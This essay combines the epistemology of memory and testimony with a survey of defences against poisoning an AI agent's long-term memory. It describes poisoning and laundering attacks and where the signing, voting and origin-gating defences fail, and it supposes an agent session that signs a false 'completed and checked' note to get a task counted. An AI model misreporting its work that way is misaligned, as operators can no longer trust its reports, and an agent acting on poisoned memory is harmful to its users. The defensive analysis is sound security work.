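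2. She ought not to believe p while withholding belief from q, because she has no reason to prefer Sherlock.
3. So it can't be the case both that she ought to believe p and that she ought to withhold belief from q.
4. So it can't be the case both that she ought to believe p and that she ought not to believe q.

The third step uses the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. A critic could reject the second step by denying that justified beliefs must be rational from the believer's own point of view. That reply does little to help an agent choose a credence, because the agent has only its own evidence to go on. The signer's real error rates determine how often the agent will turn out to be right, but the agent has to calculate with its estimates of those rates.

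Barnett sets aside some unusual cases, including one of Lackey's in which a creationist teacher tells her class that humans descended from other hominids. She doesn't believe it, but her job requires her to teach it. Lackey thinks the pupils can still gain knowledge from her. Similarly, a session that copies the result of a reliable program's check on a backup into a note might give the agent good evidence, even if the session had no opinion about the backup.

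### The detective's diary

Another of Barnett's examples concerns memory. A detective concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later reports this to the chief of police without going over the clues again. Years afterwards, when he has forgotten the whole case, he reads in his old diary that it was Plum. The puzzle is whether he is now in the same position as when he remembered the answer, or in the same position as the chief.

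On what Barnett calls the diary model, remembering is like reading a diary. A person who remembers p first becomes aware that she seems to remember p. This is evidence that she once judged p to be true, and her earlier judgement is evidence for p. She can therefore go wrong in two ways, because she may misremember what she judged or her judgement may have been mistaken. Barnett traces the model back to Descartes and finds it more recently in Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock. Pollock argued that because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, a thinker who reaches the end of a long argument no longer has the premises in mind and can rely only on seeming to remember that she established them.

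Burge holds that memory preserves justification. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory for the lines she has already proved. If "I seem to remember proving line 3" were one of her premises, her theorem would rest partly on facts about her own psychology. Burge thinks memory merely keeps line 3 available, along with whatever justification it had when she proved it.

Barnett accepts preservation for ordinary memory but rejects it for diaries. He starts from psychology. Someone who has held a philosophical opinion for years has held it for the same reasons throughout, even while she was thinking about lunch. She didn't seem to remember anything about the matter then, so a seeming memory can't have been her reason. Likewise, when the detective reports to the chief, he still believes it was Plum because of the clues. When he reads the diary years later, he forms a new belief,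 and his reason is the diary entry rather than the clues.

Barnett then argues that reasons justify a belief only if the believer holds it for those reasons. The clues can justify the detective's belief while he remembers, but they can't justify the belief he gets from the diary, since he no longer knows them. He has only what he reads in the diary and what he thinks of the man who wrote it.

Suppose a person came to believe p on Monday for good reasons and q on Tuesday for bad ones, and on Wednesday she recalls both conclusions, having forgotten nothing. Her belief in p is justified and her belief in q isn't. It's fair to judge them differently because she still has the bad reasons for q and could see that they are bad. Now suppose instead that she wrote both conclusions in a diary with her reasons, then forgot everything, and years later reads only the conclusions. She can't justifiably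 believe one entry and doubt the other unless she now knows something that distinguishes them.

Suppose an agent's earlier session checked one backup thoroughly and another carelessly, then signed similar notes about both. The later session sees two valid signatures and should give both notes the same credence until it finds a relevant difference.

Barnett also considers the idea that people are responsible for their own past mistakes in a way they aren't for other people's. On this account, the diary reader's belief in q is unjustified because she has only herself to blame for it. He rejects the idea because it would again require her to believe one entry and doubt the other when she has no reason to distinguish them. An operator may well hold the agent responsible for what its earlier session wrote, but that doesn't help the agent estimate whether the backup is good.

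### Objections to preservation

Lackey argued in 2005 that memory can generate justification and knowledge as well as preserve them. In one case, a distracted driver passes some roadworks without forming any belief about them. When somebody later asks about the route, she recalls the roadworks and believes for the first time that they are there. Her justification can't come from an earlier belief, because she had none. In another kind of case, a person believes a claim from a good source despite misleading evidence against it that he ought to take seriously. If that evidence is later discredited, he may come to know by memory what he previously only believed.

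Signed records can resemble both cases. A session might save the full output of a backup program without noticing the line "1 folder skipped". A later session can learn from that output that a folder was skipped, which the signer never believed. A note can also gain or lose support after it is signed, as Monday's note did when the disk began to fail on Tuesday.

The view that a hearer inherits the speaker's justification also faces an objection about stakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Lackey and others think this view conflicts with intuitions about how practical stakes affect which actions are rational. Suppose that on Monday nobody planned to delete anything, and the earlier session's check was good enough for a routine entry. If the agent now has to decide about an irreversible deletion, that check may not be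 enough, even if the agent inherits all of the earlier session's justification.

### Which side a signed file falls on

By Barnett's test, the backup note is a diary entry. The agent had no belief about the backup before reading the note, and its reason for believing afterwards is what the note says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives a human example, someone who knows he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents later told him. He knows the visit happened, but he doesn't remember it the way he might remember speaking at a conference. The agent knows about Monday's check in the same way that he knows about the visit.

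Within a single session, the agent doesn't need a signature to keep believing what it concluded earlier. If it ran a restore test an hour ago and still has the results in its working memory, it can go on believing its conclusion for the reasons it had then, as long as nothing suggests that the working memory is faulty. Signing the results wouldn't improve the test.

A note can include its reasons, and sometimes this reduces how much the agent has to trust the earlier session. If the session signed a mathematical theorem along with its proof, the agent can check the proof and needn't trust the session at all. If the session signed a description of a restore test, the agent would still have to trust that the test took place. A list of the digests of all the original files falls between the two. The agent could compute the digests of the files on the backup disk and compare them with the list,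 which would give it direct evidence about today's disk and leave it relying on the session only for the list.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a written record can be part of a mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers think both of them believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before Inga recalled it and Otto looked it up, because the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga.

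"The Extended Mind" treats the entries in Otto's notebook as his beliefs, but it doesn't claim this for every notebook. Otto's meets four conditions: he consults it constantly, can get at the information easily, accepts what he reads automatically, and put the information there because he had consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that the fourth was necessary.

The agent's signed files do well on the first two conditions but badly on the third, partly because of the signature. An agent that checks a signature, estimates a and b and considers the prior is not accepting the note automatically. If the harness did the checking out of sight and showed the agent only notes that passed, the agent could accept them as readily as Otto does, but it would no longer be weighing them, and its beliefs would be only as good as the notes that got through. The files may also fail the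 fourth condition. If the earlier session signed the note only to get the task marked as finished, it had never accepted what it wrote. So the agent can't establish that the note is a memory without first establishing that the signer was honest.

Many philosophers reject the conclusion even for Otto. They commonly reply that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address by looking. Clark and Chalmers answered that this makes his every action needlessly complicated to explain, when we could say that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that regular use of an object doesn't make it part of a mind, and that ink marks have meaning only by convention. Robert Rupert pointed out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For instance, people who learn one list of word pairs find it harder to learn a second list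 that pairs the same words differently, whereas writing one list in a notebook doesn't interfere with recording another.

Barnett doubts that a notebook functions just like ordinary memory, but he mainly asks what would follow if it did. In his version of the story, Otto writes down both the address and the trusted source who gave it to him, and later looks up only the address. If Otto believed the address before looking, his reason can't have been that he read it in the notebook. It must have been that his source told him. So anyone who counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind should also treat his original reasons as his present ones and judge his belief by them.

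In the case of the backup note, this would allow the agent to keep Monday's credence of 0.999 if the session's reasons were good, but it would not help the agent determine whether they were. Barnett defends preservation only in easy cases, where the person has no reason to doubt her memory. An agent that knows its files may contain false or planted notes has such a reason, so it would need to ask how reliable the files are even if they were literally part of its mind.

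### Sessions as separate reasoners

The same question arises in the theory of rational updating, which concerns how credences should change over time. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns E should set its new credence in H equal to its old credence in H given E. On this rule, an agent's earlier credences constrain its later ones directly, while a stranger's credences count only as evidence.

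Sarah Moss (2012) proposes dividing an update into two steps. First, the agent uses what it recalls from its earlier self to form provisional credences. Then it adjusts them for what it has learned since. She compares the first step to communication between two people, because both require translation when an opinion is about "here", "now" or "I". If a friend in another city says by phone, "It is raining here," the listener comes to believe that it is raining there.

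The same care applies to notes. The sentence "I checked the backup an hour ago" stays as signed, but its meaning depends on who wrote it and when. Suppose Monday's session had a credence of 0.97 that "there is a good backup now", and about one disk in a hundred fails between Monday and today. The agent should first convert this into a credence of 0.97 that there was a good backup on Monday and about 0.96 that there is one today. Only then should it adjust for new evidence, such as the operator's remark that the disk has been noisy. Without a signed date, it couldn't do the conversion.

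Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, goes further and argues that a past self has no special standing. What an agent ought to believe depends only on its present mental state, and its beliefs about what it thought at other times play the same role as its beliefs about what other people think. To support this, he imagines a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body in New York and builds one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the same person as the traveller, but Hedden says we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe from her evidence alone.

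An agent's operator can do something similar without such a machine by starting two sessions from copies of the same files. Both would read the backup note, and neither would have to decide whether it "is" the session that wrote the note. If they have the same evidence, they should have the same credences.

Against this view stands an argument, which David Lewis developed, that an agent that breaks with its earlier credences can be made to lose money for certain. Hedden gives an example. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and of 0.75 in H given E, but on learning E it will have a credence of only 0.65 in H. A bookmaker offers it two bets at the start, and a third if E turns out to be true:

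| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | $0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |
| E and H are both true | $25 | $5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| E is true and H is false | −$75 | $5 | $65 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair when the agent takes it, and an extra cent makes it look attractive, yet the agent loses about $5 whatever happens. Hedden replies that two people with different opinions could lose money together in the same way, and nobody would call either of them irrational. Treating two stages of one person differently from two people, on Hedden's view, assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Briggs disagrees about this argument, and thinks the important distinction is between sure losses that reveal incoherence and those that reveal only self-doubt.

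The agent with the backup note can leave that dispute open because it doesn't have its earlier session's credences. The note contains six words and no numbers. The sure loss does point to a practical problem, though, since the operator will pay for the same check repeatedly if every session disregards the last one's notes. This is a reason to keep better notes, but it doesn't make the present one more likely to be true.

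Hedden's rule for learning from others also covers past selves. He calls somebody an expert, relative to an agent, if the agent believes that this person has strictly more evidence and evaluates it rationally. Then:

credence in H, given that A is an expert with credence n in H = n

Monday's session knew more than the agent does about the disk on Monday, so it may count as an expert on the disk's state that day. It isn't an expert on whether a good backup exists today, because the agent may know about things that have happened since. The agent is also unsure whether the session was rational and what its credence was. Suppose that, after reading the note, the agent has a credence of 0.9 that the session was an expert with a credence of 0.99 in the backup, and that the agent's credence in the backup would otherwise be 0.5. Its overall credence in the backup should then be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 ×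 0.5, or about 0.94.

Hedden's position depends heavily on his claim that a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. If the evidence permitted several, a past self's choice among them might reasonably bind its successors, though it could not bind a stranger. He also accepts, as some readers will find hard to do, that if a bias once made somebody forget all the evidence against a claim, and she has since lost the bias without knowing this happened, her belief in the claim may now be rational. An agent whose earlier session kept only the favourable notes could be in the same position. Its belief in the backup would then be reasonable, though badly informed, until it had some reason to suspect that the notes were selective.

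### Shangri-La

In 2003 Frank Arntzenius described a case in which a true memory is useless as evidence. Two roads lead to Shangri-La, one by the mountains and one by the sea, and the guardians toss a fair coin to decide which one a traveller will take. If she goes by the mountains, she keeps her memories of the journey, but if she goes by the sea, the guardians replace them with false memories of the mountain road as she arrives.

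Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way, she can be certain that she is taking that route. Nothing happens to her memory when she arrives, but Arntzenius and Hedden think her credence that she came by the mountains should then drop to 0.5. She would have the same memories if she had come by the sea, so the probability of having them is 1 either way and their likelihood ratio is 1. That leaves only the coin toss to determine her credence. She learned nothing relevant on arrival, so conditionalization would keep her certain, which seems to be the wrong answer.

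*Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2004) disputes Arntzenius's claim to have found a limitation in the standard principles, and *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping* (McCutcheon, 2012) also defends conditionalization against him. An agent that starts a session with no recall doesn't need this dispute settled, because it has no earlier certainty to hold on to. It can ask how likely it would be to find this note if the backup were good and if it were bad.

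The traveller's memory is worthless as evidence because the guardians give a mountain memory to exactly those who came by sea. The general possibility of false memories would do less damage. Suppose the agent's harness has a fault that affects only failed backups. In 30% of the cases where the session would not have signed "completed and checked", the fault saves and signs those words anyway. With the usual figures, b rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.34, and the ratio falls from 19 to 2.8. The agent should have a credence of only 0.74, even if the fault never touched its own note. If the fault instead replaced some notes about good backups with reports of failure, it would lower a, and a note reading "completed and checked" would lose much less of its force.

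A signed diary entry can give the traveller evidence that her memory can't. Suppose she carries a signing key and, on the mountain road, signs an entry about the mountains. The guardians can still give her false memories, but they can't produce a matching signed entry without the key. Say there is a 95% chance that she would sign such an entry on the mountain road, and a 1% chance that the guardians could get the key and forge one after a journey by the sea. The entry then has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.99. She should trust the diary more than her vivid recollection. This assumes that the guardians can't also alter her means of checking the signature, and that nobody showed her false mountains while she wrote.

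If an agent has to act after learning that somebody may have tampered with its memory, it seems better for it to keep treating its notes as evidence than to give up on them entirely. Arntzenius suggested elsewhere that people who face forced irrational changes in belief might do best to abandon their credences. But a forum post on his cases, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, argues that memory loss doesn't justify this, since a past self's beliefs "are just another source of information". The agent must either keep the originals or delete them, and it needs some credence in the backup to choose.

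### A past self compared with a stranger

Even if the earlier session is a source like any other, the agent may still have good reasons to trust it more than most. Those reasons are ordinary evidence about a and b, of a kind the agent rarely has about strangers.

Shared aims are one such reason. The earlier session was presumably working for the same operator and trying to preserve the data, so it had little cause to mislead its successor, unless a reward distorted its report. But even perfect honesty would raise the session's ratio only to about 32, as calculated earlier, which is too low to justify the deletion if the agent starts from even odds. A shared vocabulary also helps, because the agent can consider what it would itself mean by "checked", whereas a stranger might use the word after only glancing at a progress bar.

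The agent's greatest advantage is that it can test itself. Using the same model, tools and instructions as the earlier session, it could prepare 100 backups with known faults and count how many it passes. If it passes five, its estimate of b is 0.05. Because the sample is small, the usual 95% interval is wide, from about 0.016 to 0.11. With a at 0.95, the ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 58. That is still far more than the agent could learn about an unknown signer. The test loses its value if the operator has changed the model or its instructions since Monday.

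The test has a weakness that comes from the same source as its strength. An agent that never thinks about folder permissions will not prepare a test backup with that fault, so it will measure a low b and trust a session that has the same gap in its knowledge. Shared blind spots also spoil a review of the earlier session's methods. Suppose the note describes how the session made its check, and the agent reads the description and approves. An outside reviewer might approve 95% of sound methods and 40% of flawed ones, so its approval has a ratio of about 2.4. If the agent approves 90% of the flawed methods its own sessions devise, because the mistakes that seemed reasonable on Monday still seem reasonable, its approval has a ratio of only 1.06. Finding the old reasoning convincing is almost no evidence that it was right. (Several notes from one session have a related problem, since one fault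 can make them all false.)

Aims can also change between sessions. Monday's session may have been told to file a standard report after every job, and the next session, with different instructions, might mistake the report for a considered judgement. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that Monday's session would have signed "completed and checked" whatever it had found, a becomes 0.96 and b becomes 0.24. The ratio of a to b falls to 4. The agent would give the same ratio to an unsigned note from a pile in which a fifth were planted, so being certain who signed this note would not make it stronger evidence.

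Finally, the agent can now find out some things that the earlier session didn't know. The earlier session had better evidence about Monday because it saw the disk that day. But it couldn't know that the operator would want to delete the originals, so it may have chosen a quicker test than it otherwise would have. It also couldn't copy files that didn't exist yet. If the operator created a folder on Tuesday, deleting the originals would destroy it even though Monday's note is true, and the agent can discover that folder only by looking at the originals.

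## What do signed memories in today's AI agents guarantee?

Most AI agents don't sign their memories. Of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only one puts any seal on its log. The designs that use signatures come mainly from research on memory poisoning, in which an outsider gets false or harmful text into an agent's memory so that a later session will act on it. The text can arrive in a web page, an email or an ordinary conversation.

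Such an agent keeps its notes in a database. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the notes closest to it in meaning and copies them into the language model's prompt. The program represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures similarity by comparing the lists.

In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a server tags every note as it enters the database. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) has each writer sign its own notes and record which earlier notes influenced them. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) emphasizes recording where each note came from more than signing it. Some companies also sign their models' reasoning.

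| Design | Who signs or seals | What the check covers | When | What a valid result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMSR | The server that saves notes | Text, session and time | On saving | The note passed through the server and has not changed since |
| MemLineage | The user, agent or tool that wrote the note | Text, time, trust label and list of influences | On saving | The holder of that writer's key signed this text and this label |
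| Origin-bound authority | A monitoring program | The monitor's log of saved notes and decisions | At each save and each decision | The log's entries still form an unbroken hash chain |
| Signed reasoning | The company that runs the model | The model's reasoning | When the model produces it | The company's model produced this reasoning |

A false note can pass any of these checks, so the designs for memory also need ways to limit the harm it does.

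### A tag from the server

SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) tags notes with HMACs, short codes that the server uses a secret key to compute from a note's text, session identifier and time. Unlike with a digital signature, the same key creates and checks an HMAC, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, and an outside auditor has to trust the server about whether a tag is valid. When the agent searches its memory, the server discards every note without a valid tag.

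Sharma tested this on an assistant for a fictional company, with 15 questions on topics such as expense limits and how long to keep personal data. The database held ten true notes about company policy, and the attacker added one to three false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and judged the answers. When the attacker wrote directly to the database, the assistant gave the false answer in 93% to 100% of cases without tags and in none with tags. Each configuration had only 15 runs, but the result hardly depends on the model, because the server removes untagged notes before the model sees them.

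Tags did nothing against an attacker who was a legitimate user. His false notes went through the approved path and got valid tags, and 93% to 100% of his attacks still succeeded. A tag, like a signature, is valid whether or not the text is true. If someone discovers that a note is false, the operator can use the session identifier to look for other notes from the same session.

In a further test, the attacker only chatted with the assistant, which saved the conversation as a memory. Nobody bypassed the server or misused its key. The attacker's false claim was among the retrieved notes in all 150 trials, and without a defence the assistant repeated it in 65% of them.

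Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every older memory. If an agent needs last year's notes, the server would have to tag them again with the new key. It should check each old tag before doing so, because otherwise it would give valid tags to anything an intruder had added.

### Outvoting a false note

The second component of SMSR deals with false notes that have valid tags. The server retrieves more notes than the model needs, say 20, and the model answers the question from five of them drawn at random. The server repeats this four more times, with a new random draw each time, and a judging model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The server then returns an answer with the most common label.

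If one of the 20 notes is false, a draw of five includes it with probability 1/4. The false answer can win a majority only if at least three of the five draws include the false note, which has probability:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

This is an upper bound because it assumes the model always repeats a false note it sees. The bound rises quickly with the number of false notes.

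| Notes retrieved | False notes among them | Upper bound | Attacks that succeeded (450 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

To keep the bound at 10% or below, the server must retrieve about 19 notes for every false one it expects. In the test where the attacker only chatted with the assistant, the full system reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 5%, but it needs ten model calls per question instead of one.

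The vote filters out claims that only a few notes support, whether or not they are true. Suppose Tuesday's warning about the unreadable disk is the only one of 20 retrieved notes that mentions a problem. By the same arithmetic, there is only about a 10% chance that a majority of the draws would include it, so the agent would usually conclude that the backup was fine. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85% in Sharma's test, but a single warning may matter more than most of the other notes.

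The judging model also has an easier task in a test, because somebody has specified the right answer and the attacker's answer in advance. In real use, it could at best group the answers that agree, with no way to determine which group was right.

### Signing a note's ancestry

Ouyang and Hou start from a case a tag can't detect, in which an agent reads an outsider's document, summarizes it and saves the summary as its own note. In MemLineage, each user, agent and tool signs its own notes with a separate key. The signature also covers a list of the note's parents, which are earlier notes in the prompt when the agent wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much it influenced the new note.

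The software records every note in a Merkle log, an append-only log that arranges digests in a tree so that a short proof can show an entry is present. To delete a note, it adds a marker naming the note and the reason, so deleting Tuesday's warning this way would leave a trace. But the log depends on a reference digest kept on the machine that runs the agent, so it offers little protection against whoever controls that machine.

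Notes also have trust labels, from 0 for a trusted source to 3 for an outside one. A derived note gets its label from its parents:

label of a new note = highest label among parents with weight above τ

The operator chooses the threshold τ. Before a sensitive action, such as making a payment or sending an email, a program called the gate checks the labels of the notes the action is based on. The gate blocks the action if any label is 2 or 3, but the agent may still read those notes and use them to answer questions.

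Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of notes leads back to an outside source and every weight along the chain exceeds τ, the last note has a label of at least 2. The weights may come from another language model, which can be wrong. The signature covers the label but shows only that the writer assigned it.

To test the design, Ouyang and Hou scripted three attacks with fixed outcomes and no language model:

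- Somebody without a registered key plants a note.
- A harmful note enters memory under the agent's own key.
- The agent summarizes an outside document and signs the summary.

Checking signatures alone stopped only the planted note, while the full system stopped all three attacks. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed against real agents. In a small trial with a real model, gpt-5.3-codex, an outside document led the agent to send an unwanted email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

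They also used six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with an agent they had set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attacker got the payment in all six tasks when the agent checked only signatures and in none when it used the full system. When the payment was blocked, the agent completed the user's own task in two to four of the six cases, depending on what the gate did after blocking.

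The system can fail when it loses track of a note's parents. If no parent has a weight above τ, the software labels the new note as trusted. Ouyang and Hou show that an attack succeeds if the agent saves a note without recording its source, or if the source has a weight of 0.2 when τ is 0.3. Repeated summaries can also lower the weight below τ. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower than the one before, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. Stricter settings prevent these failures, but one of them blocks every sensitive action based on a note without parents, including a reminder that the user wrote.

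### Does discarding unsigned notes prevent poisoning?

Discarding unsigned entries prevents poisoning of a retrieval database by people who can write to it but don't have a key. In these experiments, Sharma's tags stopped all such attacks, and so did the signature check in MemLineage. But anyone who can get a key holder to save a false statement can still poison the database, and that may take no more than a web page or a conversation.

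Suppose the signer whose notes had a ratio of 19 now copies "X" from an outsider in a fifth of cases, whether or not X is true. The ratio falls to 4, as it did when a fifth of unsigned notes were planted. Discarding unsigned notes would not raise the ratio, because the outsider's claims now have valid signatures.

### Limiting what an outsider's text can cause

In Louck's design, origin-bound authority, a monitoring program labels each note by the channel it came through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside web page, and never by its wording. The design doesn't try to determine whether the note is true. Text from outside may inform the agent's answers, but it may determine part of a consequential action, such as the recipient of a payment, only if at least two independent trusted parties confirm the value in question or the user authorizes that particular action. The user's authorization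 works once and covers only the exact tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

Louck wants to prevent laundering, by which he means hiding a note's outside origin. An attacker may rely on the agent to rewrite his text in its own words, plant the same claim in several places so that it looks corroborated, or get a trusted tool to repeat it. Suppose an outsider writes in a support ticket that a supplier's bank account has changed. The agent passes the ticket to a trusted records tool, which returns a summary containing the new account number. The tool could sign that summary, and the signature would be valid even though the number is false.

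Under Louck's rule, a tool's output is no more trusted than the least trusted thing the agent passed to it. The summary counts as outside text because the ticket was an input. The operator also keeps a list of tools that are authorities on what they return, and only their output can count as trusted. If the agent asks a listed tool for the supplier's account number, nothing in the request comes from outside. But if outsiders can edit the tool's records, it may return the false number with a trusted label. The operator therefore has to judge which tools should be treated as authorities.

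Louck compared several defences on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging notes by their content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which notes came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority also allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed. With 192 trials of each kind of attack, the true success rate of each kind could still be as high as 2%. Louck also tested a stricter version of the tracking defence, which blocks an action whenever a note's source is unclear, against the same attacks. On three models, this version stopped laundering by summary but let through 74% of the attacks that used a trusted tool.

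Louck's 47% and Ouyang and Hou's report of no successful attacks come from different tests. Louck tested his own version of the tracking approach, using attacks that remove the link between a summary and its source. Ouyang and Hou ran their main test with the simplest weighting, which gives full weight to every retrieved note and so keeps the link. The two papers differ mostly on how often software will lose track of a source. Louck's monitor also needs to track sources, because it can label a summary as outside text only if it has a record of what went into it. In his main comparison the monitor had the correct labels, so the 0% follows from its rule. When he removed the origin labels in an ablation test, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. He acknowledges that a model might still piece together a harmful value from fragments in its prompt without the monitor detecting it.

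He also checked the rule by computer in a small model with three memory slots and two sessions, and found no violation in any of its 3,270 reachable states. This proof likewise assumes that the labels are correct and that the confirming parties are independent. When an attacker controlled two independent parties and the rule required two confirmations, his attacks succeeded 67% of the time, but requiring three confirmations stopped them. When the two parties shared an upstream source, a monitor that counted them as a single party stopped the attacks, while a monitor that counted them separately let 67% through.

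Louck's guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its answers to the user. Suppose an outsider's page says that the backup is good, and the agent repeats this when the user asks. If the user believes it and authorizes the deletion, the gate has the fresh authorization it requires. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. Monday's note came from the agent's own work and didn't draw on any outside text, so neither Louck's gate nor MemLineage's would stop the agent from relying on it to delete the originals.

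### False facts with nothing to detect

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the harm from false answers in Aegis, an open-source memory system for agents that he works on. He tested it on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, he had a model write three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false exchanges gave the number as 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the database but reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

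Aegis screens each memory before saving it. In the same study, this screening caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard test set but rejected none of the 360 false memories, which contained no instructions and had no flaw except being false. To reject "15 playlists", the screening program would need the user's correct number of playlists, 20, in which case the agent wouldn't need the memory.

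Aegis also labels each memory by the channel it came through, and uses the label when it ranks search results. Leaving out terms that don't matter here, the score is:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

The trust score is 0 for a memory from an untrusted channel and 0.7 for one from the agent's own conversations with the user. An untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × wₜ/wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights on trust and similarity. Aegis shipped with weights of 0.15 and 0.60, which make this threshold 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, so their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the true ones. Accuracy with this defence was 32%, which Karunanidhi couldn't distinguish statistically from accuracy with no defence.

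He then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the required lead to 0.544. Accuracy improved to 48%, but in this test every untrusted memory was false. To see how the new weights would affect true memories from untrusted channels, he built another database with no false memories and labelled the ones that contained the answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. The search returned none of those memories for any of the 120 questions, although the agent usually said it didn't know rather than making up an answer.

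Karunanidhi concludes that, for the similarities he measured, no setting of the trust weight is usable. He tested only two settings, so his conclusion about those in between depends on the formula. To stop a false memory with a similarity lead of 0.32, the weights must require a larger lead from every untrusted memory, including true ones from the same channel. A true memory is less likely to have such a lead because nobody wrote it to match the question. A different embedding model, or a database with fewer closely related memories, might allow a usable setting.

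He suggests limiting how much of the prompt untrusted memories can fill, without lowering their scores, but he hasn't tested this. The formula treats relevance and reliability as interchangeable, although a relevant memory can be unreliable. A search program could choose memories by relevance alone and show the model where each came from, so that the model decides how much to believe each one. Models might find this hard, since the small models in Yang and Yeung's benchmark often misjudged when to follow a source whose reliability they knew.

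Signing the memories would not have changed these results. Accuracy fell to 30% even though Karunanidhi assumed that every label was correct and that the attacker could neither raise a label nor alter an existing memory, which is about as much as signatures could have ensured.

### Signed reasoning

An agent might save the reasoning behind a note as well as its conclusion, and some companies sign their models' reasoning. Anthropic's API for its Claude models returns reasoning in blocks, each with a signature. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the API checks this signature when a program sends a block back, to confirm that Claude generated it. The check matters when a model pauses to use a tool and then resumes its reasoning, because somebody could otherwise insert their own.

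For the Claude 4 models, the readable text in a block was a different model's summary of the reasoning. The signature field held the full reasoning in encrypted form.

Even the full reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

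If a block of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentions no hint, that is only weak evidence that no hint influenced the answer. The reasoning would almost never mention relying on a hint if none had influenced the answer, but it would also leave out a hint that had about 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.75, or 1.3, which raises a credence of 0.5 that no hint was at work to only 0.57. A valid signature rules out that somebody deleted a mention of the hint, but it can't raise the ratio above 1.3.

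Reasoning that mentions a hint is much stronger evidence, as with the session that admitted skipping its check. But suppose Monday's session signed its note because the operator was counting finished tasks. Its reasoning might describe a careful comparison of files without mentioning the count, and the signature on it would still be valid.
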